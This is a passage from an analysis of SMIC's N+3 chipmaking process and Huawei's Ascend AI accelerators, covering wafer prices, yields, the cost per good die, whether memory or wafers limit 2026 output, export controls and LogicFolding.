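The claim that SMIC charges 40 to 50% more than TSMC comes from a Financial Times report of 6 February 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*, the newspaper's sources were three people connected to Chinese chip designers, and the claim covered both 7nm and 5nm products. These people could well have known what SMIC charged for 7nm. But TechInsights didn't confirm N+3 until 22 months later, so the 5nm figure was probably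 a quoted or expected price.

The Financial Times also expected SMIC to start mass-producing 5nm chips in 2024, but Mora notes in *China Is Close to Manufacturing 5 nm Chips* that SMIC missed that goal. *Huawei reportedly set to produce 5nm smartphone chips* (2024), published the same day as the Financial Times report, suggested that the newspaper's anonymous sources may have had an interest in how China's chipmaking looked.

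A similar figure appeared again in March 2025, when Park forecast that SMIC's 5nm process would be 50% more expensive than TSMC's. Wccftech picked up the Kiwoom data from Jukanlosreve. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) cited Wccftech, and Sohail's *SMIC's 5nm Chip Prices Could Be Up To 50 Percent More Expensive*, another Wccftech article, then cited TrendForce. All this coverage traces back to one broker's forecast, and some of it mistakes a higher price for a higher cost.

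### From wafer price to the cost of a working die

Foundries usually sell whole wafers, so the customer pays for the bad dies too:

cost per good die = wafer price / (dies per wafer × yield)

Low yield can make SMIC's chips much more expensive than TSMC's even if its wafers cost only modestly more, and the gap is wider for large dies. Suppose TSMC's 90% yield refers to phone-sized dies, which would mean about 74% at 400 mm², and SMIC's wafers cost 50% more. If SMIC's phone-sized dies yield 70%, each good one costs 1.9 times as much as TSMC's, and a good 400 mm² die costs 3.1 times as much. If SMIC's phone-sized dies yield 30%, the multiples are 4.5 and 37.

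Park's forecast seems too low to cover SMIC's full cost. With a third as many good dies per wafer as TSMC, each die would cost SMIC three times as much even if its wafers cost no more than TSMC's. If SMIC charged only 50% more per good die, it would have to absorb the difference or get the Chinese state to pay it.

No N+3 wafer price is public. The Standard's *SMICs profit surges 39pc last year* gives an average of $907 per wafer for 2025, but that covers everything SMIC makes, mostly on much older processes. SMIC counts wafers in 200 mm equivalents, so the average for a 300 mm wafer would be about $2,000.

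Suppose Huawei pays $25,000 for an N+3 wafer, a price invented here to show when cost becomes a problem. The two logic dies in an Ascend 950 would then cost about $1,000 together if 70% of phone dies work, $2,600 if 50% work and $12,000 if 30% work. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT, the version with faster memory, sells for around $20,000. The logic dies would therefore cost a small part of the selling price at phone-die yields of 50% or more, but over half of it at 30%, before Huawei has paid for memory or packaging.

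### Why Huawei might pay it

Huawei would have no reason to pay three times TSMC's price for a comparable die if export controls hadn't cut it off from TSMC. Douglas Fuller, an expert on China's chip industry, told the Financial Times in 2024 that 5nm production might happen "if money is no object". He also wondered whether it would be only a demonstration for the Chinese government.

Since then, demand has also given Huawei a commercial reason. *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Pan and Baptista, 2026) reports strong demand for AI chips. US controls also keep foreign competitors away from Chinese buyers. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended the controls to remote access to advanced chips, and Eastland (2026), in *是时候重估中芯国际了*, expects this to speed up the switch to domestic computing. Huawei can therefore pass on costs that it would have to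 absorb in an open market.

SMIC benefits too. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (Luke James, 2026) reports that the company ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect "fairer pricing". Its net profit nearly tripled from a year earlier, to $479 million. Eastland puts utilization at 97.3% in the third quarter but writes that investors still worry about the thin margins on multipatterned chips. SMIC doesn't report N+3 separately, so its overall profit doesn't show whether the process makes money.

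Low yield also limits how many chips Huawei can get, even if it pays more. If phone dies yielded 30% instead of 70%, Huawei would get two pairs of working 400 mm² dies from each wafer instead of 25 pairs, and it could make up the difference only if SMIC had more wafers to sell.

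## What N+3 means for Ascend production

Low yields limit Ascend production only if Huawei runs out of wafers before other components. Every Ascend chip also needs memory, which Epoch AI thinks is the tighter limit. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, a commentary for the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, Liang and Li (2026) instead identify SMIC's factories as the tighter limit.

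### Which Ascend chips use N+3

The Ascend 910C depended heavily on foreign parts. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. In 2024, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers from TSMC through another company, despite export controls.

Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950 and 960 on N+3 and thinks the 970 will probably move to N+4, but it cites no teardown for the 950. TechInsights and SemiAnalysis identified N+3 in Kirin phone chips, not Ascend chips, and in June 2026 Ahmad and Wagner still described Ascend teardowns as yet to come. The timing fits N+3, since SMIC was making phone chips on it a few months before Huawei began mass-producing the 950. If the 950 is an N+2 chip instead, its yield is probably better than it would be on N+3, because SMIC has run N+2 since 2023.

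The 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which an AI model processes a prompt. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. The 950DT is for training and for decode, the stage in which the model generates its answer and repeatedly fetches its weights from memory.

The table combines specifications from Huawei's 2025 roadmap, as given in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, with the newer launch dates for the 960. Speed is in petaflops (10^15 operations per second) at FP8, an 8-bit number format.

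| | Launch | Process, per Epoch AI | FP8 speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | N+3 | 1 petaflop | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 (planned) | N+3 | 1 petaflop | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| 960 | Q1 and Q3 2027 | N+3 | 2 petaflops | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 970 | 2028 | probably N+4 | 4 petaflops | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |

### Doubling speed without a better process

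Huawei promises twice the speed with each generation, and SMIC's processes can supply very little of that. The 950 and 960 share a process, so the 960 gets no extra density at all. N+4 would be about 1.2 times as dense as N+3. If each transistor does as much work as before, the 970 therefore needs

4 / 1.2 ≈ 3.3

times as much logic silicon as the 950. The 950 has about 800 mm², so the 960 would need 1,600 mm² and the 970 about 2,600 mm². Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's near-term roadmap is mostly a packaging roadmap.

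A single die can't be much larger than 850 mm², so the 970 would need at least four dies, or seven if they stayed the present size. More dies also mean more packaging failures. If attaching each die worked 98% of the time, 96% of two-die packages and 87% of seven-die packages would survive.

Huawei could get some of the speed from higher clocks or better arithmetic units. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR is twice as fast as expected on 4-bit numbers. If its FP8 speed only doubles as planned, the extra 4-bit speed probably comes from redesigned circuits, which take up much less area than a second set of dies.

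### The 960 moves forward

On 17 September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, announced that the Ascend 960DT would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) reports that the DT is three quarters earlier than planned and the PR one quarter earlier. The 970 follows in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

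Huawei also announced a system that links 4,096 of the new chips. 杨 (2026) reports in *2026华为全联接大会* that it has 8 exaflops of FP8 compute and up to a petabyte of HBM. That comes to about 2 petaflops and up to about 250 GB per chip, close to the 2025 specification.

Launching the 960 earlier doesn't by itself increase Huawei's total compute. On paper, the 960 and the 144 GB version of the 950DT both have about 7 teraflops per gigabyte of memory. If they also share a process, they need about the same logic silicon per teraflop. A fixed supply of memory or wafers would then yield about the same total compute with either chip, but the 960 would need half as many packages. That makes large systems easier to build, because fewer chips have to exchange data.

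### The case for memory as the limit

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026:

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

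Because Ascend chips are slow, the total has the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, so Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's.

The total of 1.5 million is plausible. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei itself expected the same number. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated 800,000 units and the market researcher IDC counted 812,000. Reported deployments also provide a rough check on 910C production. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports that customers had deployed more than 1,000 systems of linked 910Cs by September. At 384 chips each, that would be at least 384,000 chips, well within the 610,000 that Epoch AI assumes Huawei built by the end of 2025.

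HBM is scarce in China because the US restricted its sale there in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by then, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Huawei will then depend on smuggling and on CXMT, which is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028. Other Chinese chip designers also want CXMT's HBM, so Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will get 75% of it in 2026 and 65% in 2028.

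The estimate of 240,000 domestically supplied 950DTs depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers only at the end of 2026 and that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend chip. These assumptions cut the estimate by three quarters. They are reasonable for a factory still ramping up, but if CXMT ramped up a few months sooner, Huawei could build many more 950DTs. Epoch AI also assumes 96 GB of memory per chip; at 144 GB, the same supply would be enough for only 160,000 chips. The smuggling estimate is weaker still, since it is based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative.

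By 2028, the speed of Huawei's chips would increasingly limit how much compute it can produce. Counting only Chinese-made HBM for Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its total compute is about 200 times Huawei's. In the 2028 estimates, the memory gap falls to 11 times as CXMT expands, but the gap in compute per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so Nvidia still leads by about 100 times. N+3 is part of the reason Huawei's chips are slower, because it has half the transistor density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

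That projection predates the September roadmap and treats the 960 as Huawei's main chip in 2028. The 970 has twice the compute of the 960 with the same 288 GB of HBM. If Huawei could ship the 970 in volume that year, it would get about twice as much compute from its HBM but need far more logic silicon per gigabyte. Production would then depend less on memory supply and more on SMIC's wafers.

### The case for wafers as the limit

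Liang and Li call SMIC's 7nm-class capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than the ability to design them. They compare wafers with design skill, not with memory, so they leave open whether wafers or memory will run out first. Their argument also covers the whole industry, in which 15 chipmakers compete for the same factories, so Huawei could have enough wafers while smaller companies wait for theirs.

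Still, Epoch AI's own numbers support a good argument that wafers limit production. Half of the chips it expects in 2026 are 950PRs, which use no HBM. Their memory is probably close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower kind found in phones, which CXMT already makes in volume. Epoch AI infers this from the chip's low bandwidth and from a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the logic to be HBM. So a shortage of HBM can't explain why Huawei makes 750,000 of these chips and not 1.5 million. Something else must limit production, perhaps the supply of wafers, packaging capacity or weak demand for a chip with slow memory.

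The 750,000 figure is Huawei's reported plan, and it didn't come from a memory calculation either. For its projections through 2028, Epoch AI assumes that HBM is the limit without testing that assumption against the alternatives. It says its figures for domestic output would be upper bounds if logic or packaging ran out first.

*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand, but either shortage would explain that.

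### How many wafers the 950 needs

Epoch AI's estimate includes 1.07 million 950-series chips. Each chip has two logic dies, so Huawei needs 2.14 million working dies in the year. The table shows how many wafers that takes at different yields, calculated by dividing 2.14 million by the unrounded number of working dies per wafer.

| Assumed yield, phone die | Good 400 mm² dies per wafer | Wafers needed per month |
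|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 50 | 3,500 |
| 60% | 32 | 5,500 |
| 50% | 19 | 9,400 |
| 30% | 4 | 42,000 |

If 20% of packages failed, as Epoch AI assumes happened with the older Ascend chips, the wafer count in every row would rise by a quarter. Selling dies with one faulty core switched off would lower the counts, to about 14,000 wafers in the bottom row.

SMIC doesn't publish its N+3 capacity. An unreliable figure from May 2025, 3,000 wafers a month, would be slightly too low even for the top row, and it is too old to describe current capacity. TechInsights has considered a scenario in which SMIC doubles its wafer capacity, but that would help only if Huawei could also get enough memory and packaging to match.

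SMIC's revenue is another check on the table. At the same invented price of $25,000 a wafer, the bottom row's 42,000 wafers a month would bring in $3.15 billion a quarter, about as much as SMIC earned from all its customers in the second quarter of 2026. Even at $10,000 a wafer, this one family of chips would account for around 40% of that total. The top row, at $25,000 a wafer, would bring in about $260 million a quarter, which fits easily within SMIC's revenue. So either N+3 yields are well above the bottom row, or Huawei accepts many imperfect dies, or it is making far fewer 950s than Epoch AI estimates.

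Huawei's phone chips compete with its Ascend chips for the same wafers. At a 70% yield, ten million Kirin chips take about 2,600 wafers a month, which SMIC could use instead to make the logic for 780,000 Ascend 950s. At a 30% yield, Huawei would get far fewer Ascends for each phone chip it gave up, because low yields reduce the output of large dies more. If yields were good and Huawei were desperate for Ascend wafers, it could give up some phones. Its launch of another N+3 phone chip in September suggests that wafers were not its tightest limit, although phones are a large business that Huawei may want to protect even if wafers are very scarce.

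The 910C could also add to wafer demand. The 430,000 units in Epoch AI's estimate need 860,000 dies of 665 mm². If Huawei ran out of TSMC dies and SMIC had to make all of them, that would take another 5,100 wafers a month at 14 good dies per wafer, more than the entire 950 series needs at a 70% phone-die yield.

On these numbers, HBM is more likely than wafers to limit production of the 950DT. HBM can't be the limit for the 950PR, but wafers could well be if phone-die yields are around 50% or lower.

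### Licensing N+3 to Hua Hong

SMIC may not remain the only company that makes N+3 wafers. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong and its affiliate HLMC on the Chinese government's orders. They say Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon could benefit as the technology spreads.

Huawei shipped just under half of the roughly 1.65 million AI cards that IDC counted from Chinese suppliers in 2025. If Hua Hong took orders from the other suppliers, SMIC would have more capacity for Huawei. Ahmad and Wagner point out that the licence would also make sanctions aimed only at SMIC less effective.

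Even with a licence, Hua Hong would have to learn to control the same quadruple patterning on its own machines, and its first large dies would probably yield worse than SMIC's. More logic wafers would also increase competition for CXMT's memory, so the licence could help Huawei make 950PRs but leave it with less HBM for the 950DT.

### Controls on DUV machines

New production lines need lithography machines, and China may still buy an older ASML immersion model. AnandTech estimates that a 5nm process without EUV needs 110 masks and that an immersion machine can process 300 wafers an hour. As a rough estimate from those figures, if every mask needed an immersion machine and the machines ran two thirds of the time, the 950 series would occupy about three machines at a 70% phone-die yield and 32 at 30%.

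The real numbers should be lower, because coarse layers can go through older machines, but the effect of tighter controls would still depend on yields. If yields are good, a ban on further immersion machines would hardly affect the 2026 output of the 950, since SMIC could keep using the machines it has. The ban would matter more if yields are poor, because it would stop SMIC from compensating in the easiest way, by processing more wafers. It would also hold back Hua Hong if that company had to buy machines for N+3. Restrictions on spare parts and repairs would be more serious for SMIC, because they could reduce the output of machines it already owns.

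### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term answer to SMIC's limits is LogicFolding, which splits a block of logic across two or more dies and bonds them face to face. Copper pads on one die join directly to pads on the other, a technique called hybrid bonding. A signal can then cross to the other die through a short vertical connection instead of a longer wire across the chip. Shorter wires save power and allow higher clock speeds.

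Huawei reports 54% more transistors per unit of footprint, 41% less power and a 13% higher clock speed for its first folded Kirin. Epoch AI notes that the chip can't achieve the power saving and the speed gain at the same time. Huawei measured the power saving at a reduced clock speed and voltage, and the speed gain at full voltage.

Huawei introduced the technique in the Kirin 9050 Pro in September 2026. It's unclear how much logic that chip folds. In the interpretation IT之家 reported, the logic is on one die and memory is on the other. Bùi compares the design to AMD's V-Cache, in which a die of extra cache memory sits above or below the processor. Ahmad and Wagner had distinguished LogicFolding from V-Cache because LogicFolding splits the logic itself. If this reading of the photographs is correct, the 9050 Pro is good evidence that Huawei can bond dies for a commercial phone, but weaker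 evidence that it can split a processor's logic between them.

Epoch AI doesn't expect the first folded Ascend, the 990, until 2030. According to 杨, Wang said the 970 and 980 would follow Huawei's "tau law". That term covers every way of reducing the time chips spend moving and processing data, including faster links between chips, so his statement doesn't mean that Huawei has brought folding forward.

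Folding won't relieve a shortage of wafers, because a folded chip uses more silicon for the same footprint. It also makes yield more important. If 70% of phone dies work and Huawei bonds them without testing first, about half of the two-die stacks will work. For 800 mm² dies with a 12% yield, only about 1% of the stacks would work. Testing before bonding would avoid most of that loss, but the bonding can still fail. Heat is also a problem, because an Ascend chip draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 W for a phone chip, and stacking makes the layer in the middle of the package harder to cool.
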